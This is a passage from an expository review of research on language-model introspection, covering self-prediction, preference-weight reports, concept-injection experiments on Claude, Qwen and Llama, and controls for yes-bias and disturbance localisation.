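A model might also predict itself better than another model does because the two models are dissimilar. Llama and GPT-4o have different training data and architectures, which may be why GPT-4o predicts Llama less well than Llama predicts itself. A near-copy of Llama might do as well as Llama, in which case Llama's advantage would come from similarity rather than introspection.

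Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested this possibility in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters, including versions of the same OLMo model that differed only in the random numbers used to start training. For pairs of sentences that differed in one feature, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, they measured how much more probability each model gave to one sentence than to the other, and which sentence it chose when asked, for example, which was better English.

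If models can introspect on these probabilities, model A's answers should match A's probabilities better than they match those of a very similar model B. Song and colleagues found no such advantage. Answers matched another model's probabilities more closely when the two models were more similar, but once the researchers controlled for similarity, a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than another model's. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. The match was weak even within a single model, with a correlation that never exceeded 0.25 in the grammar experiment.

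This may be partly due to how the models work. A sentence's probability depends on the last layer's output at each word, and in text that the user wrote, later positions can't read that output directly. The questions, such as "Is this sentence grammatical?", were also about English rather than the model, so a model may not need to use its own probabilities to answer them well. The larger models' answers were more accurate than judgments made by comparing their probabilities. So the experiment shows that models don't use these probabilities when they judge sentences, but not that they can't report them.

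Song and colleagues suggest two reasons for Binder and colleagues' positive result: Binder's group fine-tuned their models to predict themselves, and did not explicitly control for how similar the models were. The fine-tuning makes the two sets of results compatible, since Binder's models also predicted themselves poorly before training. The lack of a control for similarity is a real gap in Binder's evidence, although similarity does not easily explain why GPT-4o's predictions followed its changed behaviour. Naphade and colleagues did not fine-tune their models, but they too compared each model with a range of quite different ones, so the objection about similarity also applies to their result.

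### Reporting how much each factor counts

Plunkett and colleagues wanted models to report the reasons for a choice as well as the choice itself. They devised a set-up with fictional characters who had hidden preferences, which Atkinson and colleagues later adapted. They used it to fine-tune GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 choices. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats based on five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height. The researchers drew each character's weights for the attributes at random between −100 and +100, so the models could not infer them from common sense. Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones.

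After training each model, the researchers inferred the weights behind its new choices and separately asked it how heavily it weighed each attribute. The inferred and reported weights had a correlation of 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o mini. The original models, without this training, gave reports that were almost unrelated to the trained models' weights (correlations of 0.10 and −0.01). The models never made a choice and reported weights in the same conversation, so they could not have worked out the weights by looking back at their choices.

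Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the best human result. For characters the models had never seen, whose preferences they had to make up, it raised the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This result is less convincing, because common sense can guide both a choice of cereal for Jean Valjean and a description of what he would want in a cereal. The training may partly have taught the models how to use the rating scale.

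Still, the reports about random weights are a clear success, and they concern something that influences a decision. By Naphade's definitions, a model that reports the weights correctly has shown policy introspection, not mechanistic introspection. Plunkett and colleagues inferred the weights from the models' choices alone, without looking inside the models. A model could therefore summarise how its choices depend on the attributes without knowing which layers or features produce this dependence. Claude's description of carrying, by contrast, was a claim about intermediate steps, and many different sets of steps lead to 95.

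### Training models to explain their own mechanisms

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) came closer to studying mechanisms in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They used standard interpretability methods to get correct answers to three kinds of question about a model, then fine-tuned models to give those answers.

For the first kind of question, the explainer had to say what sort of text activates a particular direction in the residual stream. If the direction responds to "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". For the second kind, the researchers gave the target model a prompt such as "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. For the third kind, the researchers added a hint such as "Hint: B" to a multiple-choice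 question, and the explainer had to predict how the target model's answer would change without it.

On the second task, Qwen3-8B trained to explain itself was exactly right 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B trained to explain Qwen. On the hint task, the scores were 83.4 and 58.1 per cent. Without this training, Qwen scored 5.0 per cent on the second task and 8.9 per cent on the hint task. It rarely predicted that removing a hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that this happened about half the time.

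The untrained model did very poorly on these tasks, and training helped a great deal. The hint task is again about policy, since anyone could find the answer by running the model with and without the hint. Li and colleagues note that it resembles Binder and colleagues' experiments. The other two tasks are about the model's internals.

For the first task, the researchers compared several explainers of Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives each explainer's scores out of 100 for directions held out of training and for ordinary activations. The two columns use different scoring methods, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

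| Explainer | Held-out directions | Ordinary activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained (better version) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama 3.1 8B explained its own activations far better than Qwen or the 70-billion-parameter Llama did, but the closely related Llama 3 8B explained them just as well. Li and colleagues suggest that a model explains another model's activations better when its own are more similar to them. In support, the 70-billion-parameter model improved a great deal when they first trained a conversion from the smaller model's activations to its own. Without that conversion, it scored only 12.6 on ordinary activations.

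"Privileged access" here means only that a model can interpret its own activations more easily because they are already in a format it uses. A very similar model has the same advantage. Song and colleagues presumably wouldn't count this as introspection, for the same reason they didn't count a model's match with its own probabilities.

In the first task, the researchers took a vector from the target model and fed it to the explainer as if it were a word in the prompt. The explainer was therefore interpreting a vector it had been given, rather than noticing a state that had arisen in its own processing. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that, because fine-tuning changes a model, the trained Llama was strictly speaking explaining an earlier version of itself.

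Li doubts that ordinary training could teach a model to locate a computation inside its own network, such as by identifying a circuit, because nothing in that training encourages it. This is only a guess, but the arithmetic case and the very low scores of the untrained Qwen are consistent with it.

### Stored knowledge or live monitoring?

The results of Plunkett and colleagues and of Li and colleagues may not show introspection. A model might report its weights correctly because training stored a description of them, just as it stored the fact that Austin is the capital of Texas. When asked, the model would then recall "Macbeth prefers low ceilings" without consulting whatever drives its choices. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices may have created a tendency to report accurately as a side effect, without introspection.

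Naphade and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to begin its answers with randomly chosen words, then asked it what its first or second word would probably be. The model answered these questions more accurately after the training, although the training had included no questions about the model itself. Training a model to behave in a certain way can evidently also teach it to describe that behaviour.

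If a model's description of its behaviour is separate from the behaviour itself, its reports and choices should depend on different parts of the network. Atkinson and colleagues looked for this separation in Qwen3-32B. They had fine-tuned the model by adding an adapter, a set of small trainable matrices, and keeping the rest frozen, so everything the model had learned about the characters was in the adapter. They could then estimate how much each part of the adapter contributed to the model's choices and to its reports.

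The researchers compared 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair had learned the same character's preferences and made good choices, but only one produced accurate reports. For each adapter, the researchers measured how important each component was for choosing and for reporting, then calculated how similar the two sets of values were. A similarity of 1 would mean that the same components mattered in the same proportions for both tasks. The average similarity was 0.34 for the adapters that reported accurately and 0.08 for those that did not.

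Importance scores of this kind are only estimates, so the researchers also tested the overlap directly. They switched off everything in an adapter except the matrices that mattered most for one task, then measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task remained. Models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer matrices than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect. This suggests that in the accurate models, much the same parts of the adapter produced both the choice and the report, which counts against the description being stored entirely separately from the preferences.

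Accurate reports developed in a way that fits this picture. The model learned to choose well early on, while its reports were still poor, and they became accurate only later and rather suddenly, as the correlations given earlier show. Over the same period, the layers its choices depended on moved about five or six layers earlier in the network. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the preferences were at first stored too late in the network for the layers that put things into words to use them.

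They tested this idea on the smaller Qwen3-14B, which did not learn to report accurately when they trained all 40 of its layers. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, its reports became much more accurate. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them. So whether a model can report the same kind of preference can depend on where in the network training puts it.

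The delay may not be general. It did not appear in Google's Gemma 4 models, where accurate reports either developed together with good choices or did not develop at all. Even in Qwen3-32B, the reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout if the model could reason in writing first. It may have used the reasoning to make a few hypothetical choices and work out the weights from those.

The similarity score has limits too. Accurate and inaccurate reporters overlapped considerably, so a low score is weak evidence about any single model. All the accurate reporters were also built on the later checkpoint of one training run and all the inaccurate ones on the earlier checkpoint, so something else that changed between the checkpoints may have contributed to the difference. Among the 100 characters within a single model, those with higher similarity had more accurate reports, but the correlation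 was only about 0.2.

Even if a model's choices and reports share a source, that source could be a stored preference that the model looks up once to choose and again to report. The report would then be grounded in what drives the choice, but the model would not be observing its decision as it happens. Atkinson and colleagues could not have detected such observation, because their models chose and reported in separate conversations. A test for it could alter the preference inside the model only while it makes a choice, restore it, and then ask in the same conversation what the model had just weighed most heavily. A model that relied on stored knowledge would give its usual answer.

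## Noticing an injected concept and naming it

In concept injection, researchers change a state inside a model and then ask the model about it in the same conversation. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic introduced the method as a test of introspection in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which appeared online in October 2025 and as a preprint in January 2026. Quanta Magazine likens the method to neurosurgery and writes that the outcome "looked a lot like introspection". Other groups have since repeated the experiment on open models but disagree about what it shows.

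### How the experiment works

To make a vector for "bread", Lindsey gave the model the request "Tell me about bread." and recorded its activation at one layer, on the last token before the reply. The model is about to discuss bread at that point, but the activation also reflects things that have nothing to do with bread, such as the fact that a user has asked for something. Lindsey therefore subtracted the average activation for 100 other words in the same request:

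```
v     = activation for "Tell me about bread."  -  average over 100 other words
```

The difference, v, is the concept vector. Lindsey made 50 of them, for words such as "dust", "poetry" and "xylophones".

The test is a separate conversation. The user tells the model that he is a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into its mind, and that he will do so on half of the trials. The model gives a reply that Lindsey wrote in advance, "Ok.", and the user asks whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The software adds the concept vector, multiplied by a chosen strength, to the residual stream at the same layer that the vector came from. It does this at every token from just before the words "Trial 1" until the model finishes its answer.

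Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the replies. To count as a success, a reply had to be coherent, say that there was an injected thought, and name the right concept or something close to it. It also had to report the thought before mentioning the concept. In one reply that broke this rule, the tested model denied any injection, referred to "my typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported an injected thought. It could have inferred the injection from its own words.

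A reply also failed if it reported an injection but named the wrong concept. Lindsey's success rate therefore measures noticing and naming together.

### What Claude detected

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, noticed and named the injected concept on about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. The best layer for Opus 4.1 was about two-thirds of the way through the network. On 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard Claude models claimed to detect one.

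Lindsey ran only 50 trials at each setting, so 20 per cent is about ten successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 11 and 33 per cent. Zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3 per cent. Choosing the best of many layers and strengths also tends to inflate the success rate, but a fluke is unlikely because the reworded prompt described earlier gave 18 per cent.

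A "yes" from Opus 4.1 is therefore much more informative than a "no" in this experiment. Suppose half the trials have an injection, and the model reports one on 20 per cent of those trials and on none of the others. After a "no", the probability of an injection falls only from 50 per cent to 0.8/1.8, or 44 per cent.

The model missed most weak injections. Sometimes it denied detecting a concept that still affected its reply. With "ocean" injected, it wrote that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm and undisturbed. Strong injections made the model write about the concept instead of answering the question. With "vegetables" injected, it wrote that fruits and vegetables were good for it. Strengths of 2 and 4 worked best, since an injection has to be strong enough for the model to notice but weak enough for it to keep answering the question.

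Training also affected the results. Base models, which have had no training as assistants, gave frequent false alarms, and none did better on injected trials than on trials without an injection. Learning to predict text therefore does not produce the Opus models' success on its own. Versions of Claude that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals also sometimes gave many false alarms.

Lindsey checked whether injections make the model say yes regardless of the question. With the same vectors added, Opus 4.1 answered 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment and whether it gets tired. The injections did not make it say yes more often than usual.

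Some of Lindsey's smaller results hint that a model might notice an injected concept without being able to name it. When the user asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without mentioning injections, injecting a concept raised Opus 4.1's "yes" answers from 20 to 42 per cent of 50 trials. But only two of the replies under injection seemed to show awareness of the concept. Lindsey also injected random vectors, which don't stand for any concept. They had to be much larger to have any effect, but at that size Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought on 9 of 100 trials. Reversed concept vectors worked about as well as ordinary ones at a suitable strength. With both random and reversed vectors, the model named words with no visible pattern, including "mirror", "Pennsylvania" and "awareness". Lindsey suspects that the model made up the words, though it may really have detected the injections.

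Lindsey thinks noticing an injected concept needs more explanation than naming it, because steering a model towards bread makes it talk about bread anyway. One possible mechanism for noticing is a detector for activations that don't fit the context. It may be sensitive only to certain directions, since the model noticed some concepts more easily than others. Injected concepts don't occur during training, so such a detector must have developed for some other purpose.

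### Three other tests of Claude

In the test described earlier, Lindsey injected an unrelated concept over a sentence and asked the model, in separate runs, to repeat the sentence or to name a word. A grader matched the named word to one of ten, so guessing would score 10 per cent. The Opus models did best, at the same layer as in the main experiment. They did much worse without the instruction "Answer immediately".

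Lindsey also tested how models judge whether they meant to say something. Users of some models can write the beginning of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. Lindsey asked the model what word came to mind when it read a sentence, prefilled an irrelevant word such as "bread", and then asked whether the model had meant to say it. Normally the model said it was an accident. If Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" while the model was reading the sentence, the model more often accepted the word as its own, and sometimes invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept didn't have this effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the prefilled word.

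The model's answer therefore depended on its activations from before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking an earlier intention. But the injection may also have made "bread" look like a natural response to the sentence. The model could then have judged how well the word fitted without using any record of what it had planned. Lindsey suggests that the mechanism may be a circuit that compares a word with what the earlier activations predicted, which would fit both explanations.

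In the remaining test, Lindsey told models to write out a sentence while thinking about something unrelated, such as aquariums, and measured how closely their activations aligned with the vector for that word. The alignment was stronger than when Lindsey told them not to think about aquariums, though even then it was usually above the level for random words. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums had about the same effect as telling the models to do so. The test didn't ask models to report anything, so it is evidence of control over an internal state, which Lindsey notes may not require introspection.

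| Test | Where it worked in Opus 4.1 | Which Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing and naming an injection | About two-thirds of the way through | Opus 4 and 4.1 clearly best; no strong link with capability among the rest |
| Telling a concept from the text | The same layer | All above chance, Opus 4 and 4.1 best |
| Disowning a prefilled word | Slightly past halfway; no effect at two-thirds | Opus 4 and 4.1 strongest, many others weaker |
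| Holding a word in mind | Mostly the later half, gone by the last layer | All, with a larger difference in older models |

The Opus models lead on the three tests that involve a report. The best layer is different for the prefill test, so Lindsey thinks the simplest explanation is a set of separate, narrow circuits.

### The same experiment with 821 concepts

Lederman and Mahowald repeated the main experiment on Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open models in their families at the time. They used Lindsey's 50 concepts and 771 more, and varied the layer and strength of the injection. Unlike Lindsey, they scored separately whether a model reported an injection and whether it named the right concept.

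| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with an injection | 61,575 | 26,272 |
| False alarms without one | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Highest detection rate | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Lowest detection rate | 3.6% (layer 80) | 4.3% (layer 70) |
| Highest rate of correct naming | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| "Apple" as a share of wrong names | 74.8% | 21.3% |

These figures do not show that Qwen is better at introspection than Claude. Lederman and Mahowald left out garbled and off-topic replies, which Lindsey counted as failures, and at some settings only a small share of replies was coherent. They also averaged over several injection strengths, and for Llama they kept only the strengths at which detection reached 25 per cent in at least one layer.

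Within each model, though, the gap between detection and naming is large. At layer 30, Qwen reported more than half of the injections but correctly named fewer than 14 per cent. It named concepts best when they were injected at layer 70. A vector added that late passes through fewer layers before it affects the wording, which may be why it helps naming more than detection.

### Why so many apples?

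Lederman and Mahowald call detection in these models content-agnostic, meaning that the models detect that something has happened to them but not what it was. On their account, the injected concept appears in the reply only because steering makes the model more likely to talk about it. If they are right, wrong guesses should be words the model tends to produce by default.

Qwen's guesses fit this very well. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", and the next most common was "dog". Without injection, Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when asked to name a word. Even excluding "apple", its wrong guesses were more concrete and more pleasant than the concepts Lederman and Mahowald injected. Llama's wrong guesses also tended to be more concrete and pleasant.

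The explanation fits Llama less well. "Apple" was also its most common wrong guess, but when asked to name a word, it gives "apple" a probability of only 0.01 per cent and is more likely to say "cloud". Qwen's preference for "apple" also depends on the wording of the request, and the probability falls to about 2 per cent for "Pick a random word." One of Lindsey's models, a version of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals, often claimed to detect "apple" or "elephant" when nothing had been injected. Perhaps models asked to name a hidden thought produce the kind of word people choose in guessing games. Lederman and Mahowald leave the question open. Whatever the cause, a model that answers "apple" for hundreds of different concepts isn't reporting their content.

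The scoring complicates the argument. They told the grader to be very lenient and accept any word related in meaning, so "cold" would count as correct for "snow". Only clearly unrelated words counted as wrong, so it is not surprising that the wrong guesses were unrelated to the injected concept. The low rate of correct naming is better evidence, because it was low even with lenient grading.

### Three attempts to separate noticing from naming

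A model might name few concepts correctly because naming is harder than noticing, even if both rely on the same internal signal. Lederman and Mahowald therefore looked for changes that would affect only naming or only noticing.

The priming experiment put the right answer in the conversation by replacing the model's "Ok." with the concept itself, so that for "blood" the model appeared to answer the researcher with "Blood." For Qwen, correct naming rose by as much as 17.7 percentage points (from 6.1 to 23.8 per cent at layer 35), while detection rose by at most 11.4 points (from 22.7 to 34.1 per cent at layer 75). Without an injection, neither model reported one, even with the odd word in the conversation. If the models identified the concept as part of detecting the injection, the written hint should not have helped naming so much more than detection.

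The difference was small in Llama, where naming rose by 9.3 points and detection by 7.8 at layer 40. Seeing the word might also help a model that already had weak information about the concept. Priming therefore shows that the models can get the name from another source, but not that the detection signal contains no information about it.

Next, they switched off the steering at the end of the user's question, so that Qwen wrote its reply without it. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection had been at layers 50 to 90. We would expect this if Qwen detects the injection while reading the question, and steering during the reply then makes it mention the concept.

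But for injections at layers 20 to 40, switching off the steering did not significantly change how often Qwen mentioned the concept. These include the layers where it detected injections best. Continued steering can't explain the correct names there, so information about the concept must have survived in the stored keys and values. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that such information survives in a smaller Qwen model too. Lederman and Mahowald reply that a leftover effect of steering can influence a model's words without the model recognising it. That is possible, but their hypothesis then becomes harder to refute, since almost any correct name could be attributed to a leftover effect.

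They also measured how soon the guesses came in Qwen's replies, using strong injections at layers 20 to 35. "Apple" and other wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into the reply on average. Correct names appeared after about 15 words for injections at layer 20 and about 43 words for injections at layer 35. In a separate analysis, a grader read 2,915 replies a little at a time. It could often tell from the first token whether Qwen was reporting an injection, but correct names came later and were rare.

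Lederman and Mahowald conclude that Qwen gives a default word unless the steering is strong enough to move it towards the right one. Even a correct name may not reflect introspection if it takes 43 words to appear, because by then the steering has had time to affect the reply, and the model could infer the concept from what it has already written. At layer 20, however, the delay is only about three words, which leaves little time for this.

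### From the results to "content-agnostic"

The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. The models really do detect injections, since they report them often when there is one and never when there isn't.
2. When they name the wrong concept, the name has nothing to do with the one injected.
3. When they name the right concept, the name comes from steering or from the text and not from the detection.
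4. So these models have access to the fact that something disturbed their activations, but not to what the disturbance was about.

If this is right, the model has access to one variable but not another, which is a clear case of partial introspection. Lederman and Mahowald compare it to Nisbett and Wilson's account of human introspection, in which people make up explanations after the fact.

The argument depends most on the step about correct names, which has the weakest support. Llama's best layer for detection was also its best for naming, and at that layer it named the right concept in about four in ten of its detections. With 821 concepts to choose from, it could not have done this by luck. Information about the concept clearly reaches the answer, but how it does so is disputed. To settle this, researchers would need a case in which recognising a concept and being pushed towards its name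 lead to different answers.

Content-agnostic detection can still work better for some concepts than others. The concepts that Qwen detected most often included "effect", "statement" and "situation", and Claude also did best with abstract nouns. A vector's content may affect whether the model detects it even if the model can't identify that content, just as a smoke alarm may respond more readily to some materials than others without indicating what is burning.

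A training experiment also suggests that detecting an injection and naming the concept are largely separate skills. Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman, in *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, trained a small open model until it detected every injection and named the concept 84 per cent of the time. Training it only to detect injections did little to improve its naming. But the model's success at naming shows that a model can learn to turn the injected state into a name. If Qwen usually fails to do so, it may lack practice rather than a mechanism for doing it.

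### How real is the detection?

Trials without an injection show that a model doesn't report injections when its activations are unaltered. They can't show whether it detects real ones, because an injection could make the model say yes for reasons unrelated to noticing anything. To test for this, researchers have to inject a concept and ask the model about something else.

Lederman and Mahowald did this first with 20 questions to which the answer should be no. Even without an injection, Qwen said yes to two of them and Llama to one. Injections almost never changed a model's usual no to a yes, with two exceptions. Qwen claimed a special interest in fruits 22.7 per cent of the time, which may be related to the apples, and Llama said yes 11.2 per cent of the time when asked whether snakes have eyelids. Lindsey had found equally little bias in Claude with questions of this kind.

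Lederman and Mahowald then tried questions closer to the original one. They showed the model a transcript in which a researcher asks another AI model about injected thoughts, and asked whether the researcher had injected anything into that other model. The transcript contained no evidence either way. But when they injected a concept into the model reading it, at many layers that model answered yes about the other model at least as often as about itself.

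At other layers, the model said yes much more often about itself. Lederman and Mahowald concentrated on those layers, but the bias persisted there. At layer 30 and the highest injection strength, where Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29 per cent of its answers, it also agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Without an injection, it always said no to the cow question.

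Qwen detected its own injected thoughts more often, about 30 to 60 per cent of the time in this range. If the claims about hands measure how readily a steered Qwen agrees with strange statements about itself, that bias could account for roughly half of its detections at layer 30, but not the rest.

Some of the false claims may also come from real detection. A model that detects something odd, and is then asked about hands, might mistake the oddness for a sensation of hands, though the cow is harder to explain this way. Singh and colleagues reach a similar view after finding that models could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a strange prompt. If so, Qwen's access is even coarser than Lederman and Mahowald propose, since Qwen might not detect that the oddness is in its own activations.

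In an earlier version of the study, Lederman and Mahowald drew a stronger conclusion: they took the gap between Qwen's answers about itself and its answers about another model as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state. They later noticed that the prompt about the other model was much longer. When they wrote long prompts about Qwen itself, the detection rate at early layers fell to about the same low level as for the other model. Most of the gap apparently came from prompt length.

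Lederman and Mahowald then wrote a short prompt in which Qwen had to judge a separate character called Chat. Qwen said yes about Chat much more often than about the model in the long transcript, though often still significantly less than about itself. They think this supports direct access to some extent, but they no longer trust the conclusion, because small changes to the prompt change the results so much and the format with Chat was unfamiliar to the model.

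This also weakens the rest of their evidence. They used the long transcript to decide which layers gave trustworthy detection, and they ran the timing experiment only on those layers. Some of those layers may have looked trustworthy only because the comparison prompt was long. The claim that Qwen detects injections now depends mainly on how far its detection rate exceeds its rates for hands, cows and Chat. That difference is real but much smaller than the one between 53.9 per cent and zero.

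### A replication across many models

In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviewed a year of such results for the research group Eleos AI and repeated the existing experiments on a wide range of models. He also examined how accurate answers relate to chat models' habit of saying that they have no mental states because they are AIs, which might lead a model to say no regardless of what it had detected. Finally, he tested several explanations that don't involve introspection to see how much of the results each could account for.

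Shiller calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspective access and generally undermine the case for it. He does not claim to have shown that language models can't introspect. The most plausible candidates for introspection are models whose internals only the leading companies can examine, and he argues that it is now up to researchers with that access to show that their models are different.

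His argument assumes that we can't take it for granted that current training methods are likely to produce introspection. Someone who expected it to emerge in capable models would see less reason to put the burden of proof on one side. Results from open models aren't direct evidence about Claude, but they can show which controls are too easy to pass. Injections rarely turned Qwen's "no" into a "yes" on plain questions like Lindsey's, yet they led it to claim that it could feel hands, so Claude's good performance on the plain questions is weaker evidence than it seemed in 2025. Anthropic's researchers could ask Claude the questions about hands, cows and other models with the same vectors injected, and score detection separately from naming.

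## Reporting where, how strongly and in what way activations were disturbed

In *Detecting the Disturbance* (March 2026), Hahami, Sinha and colleagues measured yes-bias in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and found that it explained all of the model's apparent success at detecting injections. They then asked the model which sentence they had altered and which of two injections was stronger. A bias towards "yes" can't help the model answer these questions. The paper revises the account in an earlier version, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025).

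### A push towards "yes" on any question

Hahami and colleagues showed the model a short sentence, such as "The door opens slowly", and told it that they might inject a thought there. They added a concept vector over that sentence only, asked whether the model had detected anything, and compared the scores it gave to YES and NO. Without an injection, NO scored 3.96 points higher, which made it about 52 times as likely as YES. A strong injection at layer 0, the first of 32, reduced this gap by 3.19 points. After adjusting for the model's usual preference for NO, they found that its accuracy at this setting was 97.3 per cent.

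They then injected the same vectors and asked questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater without equipment?" At the same setting, the balance moved 3.22 points towards YES. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question correlated at 0.999 and differed by 0.01 points on average. The injection made YES more likely whatever the question, so the 97 per cent is not evidence that the model detected it.

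The adjustment also makes the result look stronger than it was. After a shift of 3.19 points, NO was still ahead by 0.77, so on average the model assigned NO about twice the probability of YES at this setting.

Lindsey, and Lederman and Mahowald, had used similar factual questions and found that injections rarely changed a "no" to a "yes". But they counted answers, which can hide a shift in the scores, as Sridharan (2026) points out in *Introspection or entropy?*. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an injection raises the score for "yes" by 3 points relative to "no" on every question. If "no" starts 8 points ahead, the probability of "yes" rises from 0.03 to 0.7 per cent, and the model keeps saying no. If "no" starts only 2 points ahead, the probability rises from 12 to 73 per cent. A model could therefore appear to detect injections while passing the control about breathing underwater.

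Sridharan repeated the comparison on 14 open models with less uniform results. On average, injections shifted answers to the detection question no more than answers to the factual ones, but the shift was much larger in some models and much smaller in others. In several models, injections also moved answers to questions such as "Is the Earth round?" towards "no", so the effect was not simply a push towards "yes". Sridharan attributes this to injections making models less certain, which weakens a strong preference for either answer. The pattern is clear across questions but noisy for individual models, and in Gemma 1B injections moved answers further towards "yes" even when "yes" was obviously correct.

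In another test, Sridharan asked models whether they detected a thought about a particular concept, such as "oceans", after injecting either that concept or an unrelated one, such as "masquerades". None of the 14 models moved significantly further towards "yes" when the injected concept matched the one in the question.

A member of Pearson-Vogel's group objected that Sridharan had left the steering on while the models answered, which adds noise where the answer forms. The objection to Sridharan's experiments is fair, but it doesn't explain the results from Llama, because the injection there covered only the earlier sentence.

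### Which sentence, and which injection was stronger

For the localization test, Hahami and colleagues gave the model ten numbered sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They wrote the start of the reply, "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE", and checked which number had the highest probability of coming next. They ran each list ten times, injecting the concept into a different sentence each time. Random guessing would be correct 10 per cent of the time.

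The model chose the right sentence up to 88 per cent of the time when the injection was at layer 2. Accuracy was 76 per cent at layer 3 with the same injection strength and 65 per cent at layer 4 with a higher strength. It fell to chance for injections beyond layer 8.

A bias towards "yes" cannot produce these results, because the reply already contains "Yes" and the options are numbers. If an injection raised the scores of all ten numbers equally, their order would stay the same. If it made the model always answer "3", the model would be right in exactly one of the ten runs. A model that always picked the sentence with the strangest content would also be right exactly once, because the text is the same in every run.

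In the strength test, the researchers injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, then swapped the strengths. At layer 3, the model picked the stronger injection 83 per cent of the time when the strengths were 7 and 3, and 73 per cent when they were 6 and 2. Guessing would give 50 per cent. For injections at layers 15 to 30, accuracy averaged 47 per cent.

Another kind of bias could still produce both results. Disturbing a sentence might make the model more likely to answer with that sentence's number whatever the question, and more so when the injection is stronger. The model would then find the altered sentence and pick the stronger injection without comparing strengths. An easy check would be to ask which injection was weaker. If the model understood the question, its answer should switch to the other sentence.

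### How the disturbance reaches the answer

Hahami and colleagues tested whether attention carries information about a disturbed sentence to the answer. They injected a concept into one of five sentences at layer 2 and measured how each head's attention from the last token changed. In layer 3, attention increased most to the disturbed sentence in all 32 heads on every trial. This happened less often in later layers. The rate was still well above the 20 per cent expected by chance in layers 4 to 8, but averaged only 37 per cent in the last 12 layers.

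The answer took longer to form. The logit lens gave the right sentence number 28 per cent of the time at layer 4, 60 per cent at layer 12 and 72 per cent at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance shrank roughly exponentially along the injected direction from layer to layer. Hahami and colleagues conclude that an early injection leaves enough layers for attention heads to detect the signal and for later layers to turn it into a number. When the injection comes late, they conclude, too few layers remain to do this, and the network weakens the signal before it can affect the answer.

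The shortage of layers is a good explanation, but the fading is harder to interpret because a disturbance can shrink along its original direction while later layers preserve the same information in other directions. For example, the probe that Rubin and colleagues trained on OLMo 3 32B could still identify the disturbed sentence almost perfectly at the end of the prompt.

Claude Opus 4.1 detected injections best at much later layers than Llama did. This may be because Lindsey kept adding the vector while Claude answered, so the disturbance was already present at that point and no attention head had to copy it from an earlier sentence.

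### Does the model only pick the odd sentence?

*Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models tend to pick a disturbed sentence whatever the question. The study used eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters and two kinds of disturbance that don't represent concepts. Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers in a vector to zero and scales up the rest to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every number. The researchers applied one or the other to the attention and MLP outputs in every layer, over all the tokens of one sentence.

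When asked which of two sentences had been disturbed, every model reached about 80 per cent accuracy or more when the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100 per cent. Disturbing only the first third of the layers worked slightly better than disturbing all of them, which fits the early-layer results from Llama.

The researchers then made the same disturbances but asked an ordinary question, such as which of two sentences was about animals rather than cities. A model that always chose the disturbed sentence would be right half the time. But every model had a range of disturbance strengths at which it located disturbances more often than chance and still answered at least 95 per cent of these questions correctly.

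This rules out an attraction strong enough to override the meaning of the text. But "Which sentence is about animals?" has an obvious answer, and a weaker attraction might affect the answer only when the text gives no reason to prefer either sentence, as with the question about disturbances. A better control would be to tell the model that someone chose one of the sentences by tossing a coin, and ask which one.

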